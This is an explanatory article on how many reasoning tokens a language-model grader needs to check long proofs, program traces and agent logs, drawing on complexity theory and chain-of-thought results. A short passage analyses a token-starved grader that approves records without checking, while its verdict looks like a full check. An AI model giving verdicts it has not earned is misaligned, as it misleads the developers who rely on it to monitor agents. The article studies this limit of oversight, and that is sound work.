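# How Many Reasoning Tokens a Language Model Needs to Check a Long Proof or Program Trace

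## What a grader has to check and what a token budget is

A grader is a language model used to check whether a piece of work is correct. (Papers also call it a verifier, judge or critic.) The record is the work being checked: a mathematical proof, a program with a trace of its run, or the log of an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line over many turns. Developers use graders to score test answers, supply the reward in training and monitor agents as they work. A grader can write intermediate text and use it to reach its verdict. How much of this text it needs for a long record is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

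### Tokens, passes and budgets

A language model handles text in tokens, chunks that range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and a paragraph at about 100 tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives an example of how odd the splits can look, dividing "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens that start with "t", "ik" and "token".

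Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers and sends all the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step lets each position collect information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then works on each position separately. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one new token. The number of layers is fixed by the model's design, so it is the same for a one-line question and a 300-page proof. A pass does a vast amount of work at all positions at once, but it cannot carry out a long chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest such chain.

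*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the serial depth of Gemma 3, a family of Google models. It counts each addition, multiplication or simple one-variable function inside the network as one operation, and a sum of many numbers as a tree of pairwise additions (four numbers take two levels). For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, one pass over n tokens has a serial depth of at most 11,322 + 20·log₂ n, which comes to 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound. The true depth may be much lower. Each operation is also very small, and anything a person would recognise as a step of reasoning presumably takes many of them.

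Writing a token and reading it back changes the picture. After a pass, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again on the longer text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as a recursion. If f maps a text to its next token and the dot means joining, then

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

Inside the network, information moves only up through the layers and forward to later positions. It can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through a written token, so each token the model writes adds one more pass in series with the earlier ones. Writing 1,000 tokens raises the bound for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma from under 12 thousand serial operations to under 12 million. In general, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues,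 2024), the network's depth limits the number of serial steps when there are no intermediate tokens, and k intermediate tokens raise the possible number to k. Each token carries limited information because it is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, so a large intermediate result takes many tokens to write.

A reasoning token is a token that the model writes and reads back before its final answer, and a sequence of them is a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands per problem. The token budget, B, is the maximum number of reasoning tokens a grader may use on one record. The output cap and the context window both limit B. The output cap is the most tokens a model may write in one call, and the context window is the most it can hold at once, including input, reasoning and answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most current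 Claude models have a window of one million tokens and an output cap of 128,000. A record of 950,000 tokens would leave such a model at most 50,000 for its reasoning and answer, which is less than the output cap.

### Three situations for a grader

The same piece of work can be hard or easy to check depending on how much of it the record contains. A very small program is enough to see this:

```
x = 3
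repeat T times:
    x = last three digits of x * x
```

With T = 8, the variable x runs through 3, 9, 81, 561, 721, 841, 281, 961 and 521.

Suppose first that the grader sees only the program and the claimed result, "after eight steps x is 521". To check the claim, it has to redo the computation or find another way to get the answer. Redoing it takes eight squarings, each of which can start only after the previous one has finished, so the serial depth grows with T.

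A full trace is a record that writes out the state after every step, which here means the whole list of nine numbers. It lets the grader test whether 561 squared ends in 721 without knowing anything about the other steps. A test like this, which looks only at one step and a fixed number of earlier places the step refers to, is a local check. The grader can do local checks in any order or all at once, but it can't skip any. In the trace 3, 9, 81, 561, 721, 851, 201, 401, 801, the only fault is the step from 721 to 851 (the square of 721 ends in 841). Every later step follows correctly from the one before it, but the result is still wrong. In the trace 3, 9, 81, 561, 721, 159, 281, 961, 521, the step to 159 is false but the final value is right, because the squares of 159 and 841 happen to have the same last three digits. A grader that compared only the final values would pass this trace, which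 is fine for a user who only wants the number but not for a referee who has to certify the derivation.

An argument with gaps falls between these two situations. Let T be one million. A full trace would have a million lines, but a short argument is also enough: "x is 81 after step 2 and again after step 22, so the values repeat every 20 steps, and after a million steps x is what it was after step 20, namely 921." This argument is sound, but it leaves out the squarings up to step 22 and the remark that a million exceeds 20 by a multiple of 20, which the grader has to supply. The amount of work depends on how large the gaps are and whether the grader can see how to fill them, and the length of the record is a poor indicator of either.

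Real records differ in how much they leave out. A proof written for a proof-checking program is close to a full trace, while a journal proof skips steps that its readers can fill in. The record of a program run may contain only its output, or a line for every change of state if that logging is turned on. Agent logs usually show each command and its output, but not the state of every file on the machine. For example, a test in turn 340 might pass only because the agent changed a settings file in turn 12. If the log points back to turn 12, a grader can check turn 340 locally. Otherwise, the grader has to find the connection.

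### How the cost grows

Theorems about reasoning tokens describe how the number of tokens grows with input length. A quantity f(n) is O(g(n)) if some constant C > 0 satisfies f(n) ≤ C·g(n) for every n, and Ω(g(n)) if some constant C > 0 satisfies f(n) ≥ C·g(n) for every n. O therefore gives an upper bound and Ω a lower bound, each up to a constant factor. A grader that spends 300 tokens on preliminaries and 20 on each of T steps uses 20T + 300 tokens. This is O(T), since it never exceeds 320T, and Ω(T), since it never falls below 20T. The grader uses 20,300 tokens for a thousand steps and 200,300 for ten thousand. A grader that compared every step with every earlier one would make about half a million comparisons for a thousand steps and about 50 million for ten thousand, which is quadratic growth, O(T²). Over the same range, the base-2 logarithm of T rises only from about 10 to about 13.

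O(T) notation omits the constant factor, which matters a great deal to a grader with a limited token budget. If the grader uses c reasoning tokens per step, the total is O(T) whether c is 1 or 1,000. Over 10,000 steps, that is the difference between 10,000 tokens and 10 million.

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources a solution needs. For parallel computation their standard model is the circuit, a network of simple gates through which signals run one way. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Four classes matter for graders:

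- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. ("Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of the input length, such as n³.)
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A transformer that answers at once stays within this class, on the usual assumptions about numerical precision.
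- L contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough for a few counters and pointers into the input, and not enough to copy the input.
- P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

Each of the classes AC0, TC0, L and P contains the one before it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) summarizes what is known about the gaps between them. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than L or that L is smaller than P, and even whether TC0 equals P remains open. Most theorists believe TC0 and P are different, and many claims of the form "no transformer can do this in one pass" depend on that belief.

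A problem is complete for P if it lies in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. The textbook example is circuit evaluation, which asks for the output of a circuit given its description and input values. The circuit can have any depth, and the obvious method evaluates it one gate at a time. If TC0 circuits of one fixed depth could evaluate all such circuits, then TC0 would equal P. As with the squaring program, the grader's work depends on what it is given. A grader given only the claim that the output is 1 must evaluate the whole circuit. If it also receives the value at every gate, it can check each gate locally and combine the results with a single large AND.

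Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can decide every problem in P with polynomially many reasoning tokens, though they add that so many passes through a large model are likely intractable in practice. Theorems of this kind are about the worst case, so a task counts as impossible if a model must fail on some inputs, possibly rare ones. In Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, the computer scientist Daniel Hsu points out that a model might still handle special cases of such a task well. The squaring program is one of those special cases. Li and colleagues list iterated squaring among the tasks that researchers conjecture to be inherently serial, but the program keeps only three digits, so its values soon repeat and allow a shortcut. For a modulus hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works without the modulus's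 factors. The positive theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

### A starved grader and its verdict

Suppose a grader has 30,000 reasoning tokens, the squaring program has run a million steps with a very large modulus, and the record contains only the claimed result. The grader cannot write even one token per step, but it can still answer "correct", and that answer looks the same as one given after a complete check. Measuring accuracy over many records may not reveal the guessing either. If 90 of 100 records are sound, a grader that approves everything is right 90 times and misses all ten faulty records.

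When a response reaches the token limit a developer has set, OpenAI's interface marks it as incomplete, sometimes before any visible text has appeared. A shortage is harder to detect when the model stops early on its own. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the maximum output as a strict limit and the "effort" setting as soft guidance on how much work to put in. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much, that at low effort it skips reasoning on simple tasks, and that steering it towards less reasoning may reduce quality. A long record that looks simple could therefore get a short check and an answer that looks complete. The user cannot read the full chain of thought to see how thorough the check was, because Anthropic returns at most a summary of it, and on many models returns none by default.

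The number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI reports with each response, gives some evidence of how much a grader checked. If a grader used 1,000 tokens on a record of 10,000 steps, most steps never got a written check of their own. This alone doesn't prove that the grader guessed, because a single forward pass works on all positions at once and could in principle make many local checks on a full trace without writing anything. That explanation is much less plausible when the grader is given only the final result, because the steps then have to be worked out in order.

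A grader with enough tokens can still reach a wrong verdict, because it can get individual steps wrong. The execution error rate is the chance that it gets a given step wrong when it redoes a computation. If that rate is one in a thousand and errors are independent, the grader completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power 1,000), and 10,000 steps almost never.

Checking a written record involves two other rates. The miss rate is the share of faulty steps that the grader passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps that it rejects. If a record has one faulty step, the grader has one chance to catch it, however long the record is. But every sound step is another chance for a false alarm, so a grader with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand will accept every step of a sound 1,000-step record only about 37% of the time. Both rates may also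 get worse as records grow, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the context fills up. Rates measured on short records can therefore understate how often a grader will err on long ones.

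## What theory says a given number of reasoning tokens can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal relate the number of reasoning tokens to two older measures of difficulty, the time and the memory that a Turing machine needs. Write TIME(t) for the problems such a machine solves in O(t) steps, SPACE(s) for those it solves with O(s) cells of memory, and CoT(t) for those that some transformer solves after writing t reasoning tokens. With t depending on the input length n, they prove that

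TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)),
CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),
CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors.

With t reasoning tokens, a language model can compute anything a Turing machine can compute in t steps, but it cannot solve a problem that needs much more than t cells of memory or much more than t² + n² steps, where n is the input length.

The two limits have short proofs. For the memory limit, one forward pass lies in TC0, and therefore in L, so a Turing machine can carry it out with O(log n) cells of working memory. To run the whole chain, the machine stores the tokens written so far, at most t, and clears its working memory after each pass. For the time limit, the machine runs n + t passes, each of which does a little arithmetic at no more than n + t positions.

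### The ladder

Putting different growth rates into these bounds gives a hierarchy of complexity classes. The second column lists the number of reasoning tokens at each rate for a record of 50,000 tokens, with constant factors set to 1.

| Reasoning tokens | At n = 50,000 | What some transformer can do | What no transformer can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Some problems in TC0 | TC0 |
| O(log n) | about 16 | No concrete gain known | L |
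| O(n) | 50,000 | Every regular language, and every linear-time Turing machine | Context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial | 2.5 billion for n² | Everything in P | P |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds even less than the table suggests. Li and colleagues lowered the upper limit from L to TC0 for models that store numbers in fixed-point form. If the chain has only O(log n) tokens from a fixed alphabet, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This argument is asymptotic, though, and sixteen tokens may well help an actual model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of chains of length log₂ n grows roughly like n¹⁷, and checking them all would take more work than any real network does in one pass.

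Theory also covers chain lengths between logarithmic and polynomial. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, divide a chain of (log n)ᵏ tokens into blocks of log n tokens. Each block fits in a constant-depth circuit, so the whole chain fits in a circuit of depth O((log n)ᵏ⁻¹). For a 50,000-token record, (log₂ n)² is about 244 tokens. A grader whose chain grew at that rate could only do work that a circuit of roughly logarithmic depth can also do.

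A transformer can carry out some long serial computations once the number of reasoning tokens grows linearly with the input length. One example is recognising a regular language, which is a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. Such a machine reads the input once, left to right, and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times and the task is to say whether every cup is back in its place. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so a finite-state machine can track them. A transformer can do the same by writing down the arrangement after each shuffle, which takes n + 1 tokens. A transformer that answers without reasoning tokens cannot solve this task at every length unless TC0 equals NC1, a class that contains it, and most theorists doubt that the two are equal.

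The upper limit for a linear number of reasoning tokens is the context-sensitive languages, which a nondeterministic machine can recognise with memory proportional to the input. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that O(n) tokens cannot handle all context-free languages, which describe nested structure such as program syntax, unless someone finds a way to parse them all in roughly quadratic time.

These results depend on a mathematical model of the transformer. All of them assume logarithmic precision: a number inside the network has at most c·log(n + t) bits, enough to hold a position in the text. The positive result, that t tokens simulate t machine steps, needs three more assumptions:

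- Attention is saturated. Each attention head spreads its weight equally over the positions with the highest score and gives the rest nothing.
- Masking is strict. A position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself.
- Normalisation is "projected pre-norm". An ordinary transformer rescales a whole vector before each sublayer, and this one can pick out part of the vector and rescale only that.

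The limits hold with or without these three. Deployed models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 theorem by Jiang and colleagues that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the chain's length.

### A Turing machine at one token per step

A Turing machine has a tape of cells and a head that sits over one cell. At each step, a fixed table uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. To simulate the machine, a transformer must keep track of the tape's contents, which can be far too long to fit in one token.

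In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token records only what changed: the new state, the symbols just written and the directions the tape heads moved. The vocabulary needs a separate token for every combination. For a machine with 100 states, four tape symbols and three tapes (input, work and output), that makes 100 × 4² × 3³ = 43,200 tokens, a plausible vocabulary size.

The transformer recovers the symbol under the head from the list of changes. Take a work tape whose head starts at cell 0:

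| Token | Head at | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 0 | 1 | right |
| 2 | cell 1 | 0 | right |
| 3 | cell 2 | 1 | left |

To produce the fourth token, the transformer first adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. Then it finds the most recent token written with the head at cell 1. This is token 2, which wrote a 0, so the head now reads 0. If there were no such token, the cell would still be blank. A feed-forward network then looks up the next change in the machine's table and outputs it.

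The awkward part is that attention computes averages, not sums. Averaging the moves gives the head position divided by a count, and the count differs from one position in the text to the next, so the transformer cannot compare two such fractions directly. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. From x/i and 1/i the network forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length 1. The factor 1/i cancels, and the result depends only on x. For two numbers q and k, the inner product of the hashes is

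(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 exactly when q = k. An attention head that scores earlier tokens by this product finds every visit to the current cell, and a tiny bonus for later tokens picks out the most recent one. Strict masking stops a position from finding itself.

The theorem depends on logarithmic precision, which allows as many bits as the tape requires. The hashes of neighbouring cells i and i − 1 have an inner product of about 1 − 1/(2i⁴). Near cell 10,000 this differs from 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, while standard 64-bit arithmetic spaces the numbers just below 1 about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. So 64-bit arithmetic could not reliably tell the two cells apart, let alone the 16-bit arithmetic common in language models. The theorem shows that one token per step is possible in principle, but a deployed model that tracks a long tape must be doing it some other way.

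### A circuit at one gate per token

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by simulating circuits, and they need only numbers of constant precision, in vectors whose length grows with log n. The transformer writes the value of one gate per token, with each gate after its inputs. For example, if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a circuit that computes "x₂ and not x₁" takes two tokens. The first is the value of "not x₁", which is 1, and the second is the value of "x₂ and the previous gate", which is also 1. At each position, the position encoding (the vector that represents a token's place in the text) holds the type of the next gate and the places of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values and the feed-forward network combines them. A circuit with T gates takes O(T) tokens.

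With polynomially many tokens, this gives a class called P/poly, which contains P and is larger. It is larger because Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal require one transformer for all lengths. Circuit theorists likewise allow a different circuit for each length, and here the circuit's wiring is stored in the model's parameters. The definition doesn't require an algorithm that produces the wiring, so the circuit for each length n can have a bit built in that no algorithm could compute from n. P/poly therefore contains even some undecidable problems. A developer has one set of weights for records of every length, so P is the relevant class for a grader.

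In this construction, the tokens must contain intermediate results, because each pass uses gate values the model has already written. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a model wrote dots in place of a calculation of the same length and did no better than one that answered immediately. A high token count is therefore poor evidence of a thorough check if the tokens contain no intermediate results.

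The number of reasoning tokens in a chain of thought therefore grows with the number of gates in the circuit, even when the circuit has few layers. Xu and Sato compare chain of thought with "latent thought", in which the network feeds its internal vectors back in without turning them into tokens. A circuit with a million gates arranged in 20 layers takes about a million reasoning tokens but only about 20 rounds of latent thought, provided the vectors are large enough to hold the values of many gates.

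### A stricter model of attention

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer can average over a million earlier tokens and get an exact answer. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) count tokens in a model that rules this out, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). A BAPO must compute the next token correctly wherever the text is split into a prefix and a suffix. It can use the whole suffix, but from the prefix it gets only a summary of *a* bits, which can't depend on the suffix, and at most *b* individual tokens. The numbers *a* and *b* stay constant as the input grows, and the computation has no other limits.

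That last freedom turns out to be a problem. A BAPO can solve any decision problem on inputs up to length n with n + 1 tokens, simply by copying out its input. Wherever the cut then falls, one side of it contains a complete copy, and since nothing limits the computation on either side, that side can work out the answer and pass it on as a single bit. This would work even for undecidable problems. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore add a condition they call self-consistency: a model of the same restricted kind must be able to compute the summary of the prefix. Under this condition, they show that a Turing machine with running time t(n) and memory s(n) costs on the order of

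t(n) · max(n, s(n))

tokens. Take a run of 10⁶ steps that uses 10⁴ cells, on an input of at most 10⁴ tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 10⁶ tokens for it. The self-consistent BAPO construction needs about 10¹⁰, and five times as many if the input is 50,000 tokens long.

Most of the gap comes from finding the head, which Merrill and Sabharwal do by averaging over all the earlier moves. A BAPO with constant a and b cannot even tell in one step whether more moves went right than left. The extra factor max(n, s(n)) is about the number of tokens needed to write out the input or the tape again at each step. Tomlinson and colleagues note that the bound falls to O(t(n)) if the token alphabet can grow with the memory, because tokens can then encode positions.

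For programs and logs, the lower figure seems more accurate. A model that follows a program can write "total = 17" and later find the latest line containing "total", so it doesn't have to copy out every variable after every step. It still needs several tokens for each step, so 10⁶ steps might take about 10⁷ tokens.

Both figures are also upper bounds, from methods that work for any machine, and a method designed for one task can be much cheaper. To decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, Tomlinson and colleagues get O(n²) tokens by simulating a machine and O(n log n) by counting directly. Following a chain of k pointers through a list takes k tokens however long the list is. If turn 340 of an agent's log refers to turn 12, and turn 12 to turn 5, the cost of tracing this in the model depends on the number of references, not on the length of the log. (For some tasks there are also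 proofs of a minimum token count, which the next section covers.)

### One long chain against many short ones

A developer can also spend tokens on several independent chains and take the majority verdict. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compare this with a single long chain on graph connectivity. The task is to say which of two points in a graph, t₁ or t₂, is connected to a third point, s, given that exactly one of them is. One chain of polynomial length solves it by searching outward from s. But if TC0 does not contain L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length beats chance by at most a margin that vanishes as the graph grows.

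The proof converts the whole vote into one circuit. A randomly sampled chain of constant length amounts to a constant-depth circuit that takes some random bits as extra input, and the vote adds a majority gate, which TC0 allows. If the vote reliably beat chance on connectivity, then for each input length, some fixed choice of the random bits would work for every input. Fixing those bits would give a TC0 circuit for connectivity, so TC0 would contain L.

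For chains of thought longer than a constant length, Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the transformer with a simpler model, in which an algorithm learns about a graph only by asking for the neighbours of one point at a time. They assume, for heuristic reasons and without proof, that the number of these queries a chain can make is at most proportional to its length. On a graph of two separate paths of length L, L − 1 queries are enough to get the right answer. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the chance of a right answer is exactly one half, so voting over repeated attempts doesn't help, however many there are.

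Their other example is a row of d junctions, each joined to the next by a short route of l edges and a long one of 2l, so the shortest path has l·d edges. The algorithm starts at s, can query only points it has already come across, and has to guess at each junction which route is shorter. With 200 junctions and 2.4·l·d queries, one run succeeds at least 98% of the time. With half as many queries, a run is right at most 50.25% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 7,500 runs to be right two times in three. With 400 junctions, it would need more than a billion.

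If a grader has only a claimed result and must redo a serial computation to check it, running the grader five times with too few reasoning tokens each time gives five guesses. Voting still helps when each chain is long enough to finish but occasionally makes a mistake. If the grader instead has a full trace, separate chains can check different steps.

### What "polynomial" leaves open

Polynomially many tokens suffice for everything in P, but that polynomial could be n, n² or n¹⁰. If a model simulates a check at one token per step, a 50,000-token proof takes 50,000 tokens to check in linear time, 2.5 billion in quadratic time and 1.25 × 10¹⁴ in cubic time. At an output cap of 128,000 tokens, the quadratic-time check would take more than 19,000 responses.

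Part of this token count comes from the Turing machine rather than the task. The head moves one cell at a time, so returning from the end of a 50,000-token record to the start takes 50,000 steps, while an ordinary computer needs one memory access. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of searching a directed graph, which takes linear time with random access to memory and quadratic time on a tape. They suspect that transformers can do it with fewer tokens than the simulation uses. Attention has a kind of random access, and it can compare one line with all the earlier lines in a single pass. Their time limit also permits this, because it allows t tokens to do up to about t² steps of work. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a quadratic-time check of the 50,000-token proof with 50,000 tokens or fewer. By the same limit, a check that requires cubic time would need at least about 11 million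 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The constants are equally unsettled. "One token per step" assumes a vocabulary designed for one machine and a network with that machine's transition table built in. A grader has to handle many kinds of record with one set of weights and a vocabulary made for ordinary text. It would have to simulate a general-purpose machine that reads its instructions from the input, and spell out each step in words and numbers.

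Training may not find such a construction even if one exists, but evidence from small models is somewhat encouraging. Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects, a task much like cup shuffling. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, which is chance for five possible answers, while models trained to write out each partial result learned the task well. But the researchers designed those chains by hand and trained on each input length separately, so the models did not have to discover the method or apply it to inputs longer than those they were trained on.

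A model may not use a method that seems available to it. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones in a string step by step, it often refused or gave a wrong total without working through the steps. With internal reasoning on, it got nearly all such strings right.

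## Proofs that some tasks need a minimum number of tokens

The simulations of Turing machines and circuits show that a certain number of reasoning tokens is enough. A lower bound is harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out every shorter chain of thought, including chains written in codes no person would think of.

Researchers have proved such minimums for a few simple tasks that a grader could encounter in ordinary records. Suppose each line of a log either flips a setting or leaves it alone, and the agent claims that the setting ended up on. To check this, the grader must decide whether the number of flips is odd or even, which is the parity problem. Checking the claim "most of the 5,000 tests passed" is a majority problem. Checking "this module never loads that one, directly or through others" is a reachability problem on the graph of imports. In each case the record contains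 raw data and a claim but no running totals, and an ordinary program can check the claim in time proportional to the size of the data.

### Hard attention

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025, cited in some papers under the name Bavandpour) proves bounds for transformers with unique hard attention. In these transformers, each attention head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. Softmax attention comes close to this when one score is far above the rest. The bounds hold even if the feed-forward network can compute any function, the vectors are as wide as necessary, the chain's vocabulary grows with the input, and each input length has its own transformer. Only the number of layers, L, and heads per layer, H, must stay bounded.

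The main theorem is about restrictions, which fix the symbols at some input positions and leave the others free. Suppose a hard-attention transformer computes a function f of N symbols with a chain of sublinear length, meaning that the chain's length divided by N goes to zero as N grows. Then for any fraction C below 1 and every large enough N, some restriction leaves at least C·N positions free and still forces f to a single value. With C = 0.99, for example, fixing the right symbols at no more than 1% of the positions determines the value of f.

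The logical AND of N bits has this property because a single 0 makes the result 0. Parity lacks it because the last bit still determines the answer even when 999,999 of a million bits are fixed, so any chain for parity must have length Ω(N). The same reasoning applies to majority, because fixing 1% of the bits cannot determine the result.

It may seem obvious that a head which looks at one position needs many tokens to take in N bits. But one head is enough for AND: it attends to a 0 if there is one, and every position in the input competes to be chosen. The proof has to show that this competition cannot carry enough information. It goes in four steps:

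1. Fix a small share of the input symbols at random. Amiri and colleagues adapt a lemma that Hahn proved in 2020, which removes one layer at a time. With some positive probability, every internal vector at an input position now depends on at most c of the free symbols, where c depends on the number of layers, the number of heads and the alphabet, but not on N. A suitable restriction therefore exists.
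2. Fix the first chain token. It depends only on the vectors at the last input position, so fixing at most c·L more symbols determines it.
3. Fix each later token in turn, working up through the layers and through the heads in each layer. For each head, find the position that could reach the highest score on any input still allowed. If that position is an earlier chain token, its contents are already constant. If it is an input position, fix the c or fewer symbols that give it that score. Either way, the head can no longer look anywhere else.
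4. Count the cost. Each token uses up at most c·H·L input symbols, so a chain of M tokens uses up at most c·H·L·M. If M grows more slowly than N, this is a vanishing share of the input. The whole chain is now constant, and so is the answer at its end.

Suppose c were 10, with two layers and two heads. Each token would then use up at most 40 symbols. If the random step left 90,000 symbols free, a chain of 1,000 tokens would leave at least 50,000 of them free. The chain's answer could not depend on any of those symbols, so it would be wrong about parity on half of the remaining inputs.

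Amiri and colleagues apply the theorem to four tasks and give chains that match the bounds, or nearly so:

| Task | Minimum under hard attention | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | Ω(N) | The running parity after each bit |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | Ω(N) | O(N log N), with a Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | Ω(N) | The smaller half of the numbers, in order |
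| Reachability in a directed graph with E edges and V nodes | Ω(E log V) | Breadth-first search, O(E log V) |

The bound in the last row includes a logarithm because each edge takes about 2·log₂ V bits to write, so the bound is linear in the length of the input. The proof of this bound turns parity into a graph problem. For example, each position in a bit string can have an "even" node and an "odd" node, with a 1 linking each node to the opposite kind at the next position and a 0 linking it to the same kind. The path from the first even node then ends at the last odd node exactly when the string has an odd number of 1s.

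For regular languages, the tasks a finite-state machine can do, a hard-attention transformer needs no chain if the task is in AC0 and Ω(N) tokens otherwise. The cup-shuffling task needs a linear chain because it includes parity as a special case, in which each step either swaps the same two cups or leaves them alone. Under hard attention, writing the arrangement after every shuffle is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

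### Bounded attention

The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) instead restricts the flow of information. Wherever the text is split into a prefix and a suffix, only an *a*-bit summary of the prefix and at most *b* of its tokens can reach the suffix. Tomlinson and colleagues select the tokens with a function *g*, which scores each prefix token based on its value, its position and the suffix, and keeps those with the highest scores. Another function, *h*, produces the next token from the summary, the selected tokens and the suffix. Its output must be correct however ties in the scores are broken.

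Tomlinson and colleagues prove that majority needs Ω(n) tokens by building two inputs that a short chain cannot tell apart. Take a = 1, so the summary is a single bit, and consider three prefixes, each with a suffix of its own:

| Prefix | Suffix | Ones | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 001 | 4 | 2 |
| 011 | 011 | 4 | 2 |
| 001 | 111 | 4 | 2 |

One bit has only two values, so by the pigeonhole principle two of the three prefixes have the same summary. If they are 111 and 011, appending the suffix 001 to both gives 111001, which has a majority of ones, and 011001, which is a tie. The summary and suffix are the same for both strings, so h can't distinguish them.

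The b attended tokens could still differ between the two prefixes, so the proof adds masking tokens, which are extra zeros and ones, equal in number, that all the prefixes share. For every possible summary, every suffix and every step of the chain, masking tokens fill the positions where a zero or a one would get the highest scores. The bits that differ between prefixes go into the remaining positions. Now h receives the same summary, the same attended tokens and the same suffix for both inputs, so it writes the same first token. That token joins the suffix, and the same argument applies at each later step. The two chains therefore stay identical to the end and give the same answer, which is wrong for one of the inputs.

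A longer chain needs more masking tokens, and the construction breaks down only when they no longer fit into the input. The count in the proof gives a minimum of about

n / (2^(2a+2) · b)

tokens. With a = b = 1, this is n/16, or about 3,100 tokens for an input of 50,000 bits.

The same method gives linear bounds for two more tasks. In triplet matching, the task is to decide whether the last of n numbers and two earlier ones add up to a multiple of a given modulus. The proof uses a + 1 pairs of numbers, each matching a different final number. Including or leaving out each pair gives 2^(a+1) prefixes, twice the number of summaries, which is 2^a. For reachability, the proof places 2a + 4 long paths side by side and rearranges the connections between them in one layer. At least (a + 2)! arrangements remain after masking, which is also more than the number of summaries. This gives a bound of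 Ω(m) for a graph with m edges.

A task can be too hard for one step and still need few tokens, such as following k pointers through a table. If k grows with the size of the table, however slowly, no BAPO with constant a and b can do this in a single step, but k tokens are still enough. With 50,000 entries and k = 16, that is 16 tokens, whereas a linear requirement would mean thousands. The graphs in the reachability proof need many tokens because each of their paths contains a constant share of all the edges, so following one takes a number of steps proportional to the input.

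### Parity separates the two models

Parity needs a chain of thought that grows linearly with the input under hard attention, but a BAPO can compute it without one, using a = 1 and b = 0. The summary is the parity of the prefix, and h adds the parity of the suffix. A lower bound therefore depends on both the task and the model of attention. In the log-precision model of Merrill and Sabharwal, even majority needs no reasoning tokens, because one attention head can average all the bits and compare the result with one half.

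Some evidence supports hard attention as a model of real transformers. Researchers have found many attention heads in trained language models that concentrate on a few positions. Transformers trained without a chain also fail at parity on long inputs, although some settings of their weights would solve it. Amiri and colleagues cite an explanation by Hahn and Rofin. Changing any one bit changes the parity, and a transformer that represents such a sensitive function sits in a very sharp minimum of the training loss, which training does not find when inputs are long. This argument also applies to softmax attention, but it explains only why a chain is necessary, not why the chain must be linear. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with another kind of attention could learn a sublinear chain for any of their four tasks.

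The main argument against hard attention is that it is too weak. One pass of a hard-attention transformer stays within AC0, so it cannot decide majority, while softmax heads can do so by averaging.

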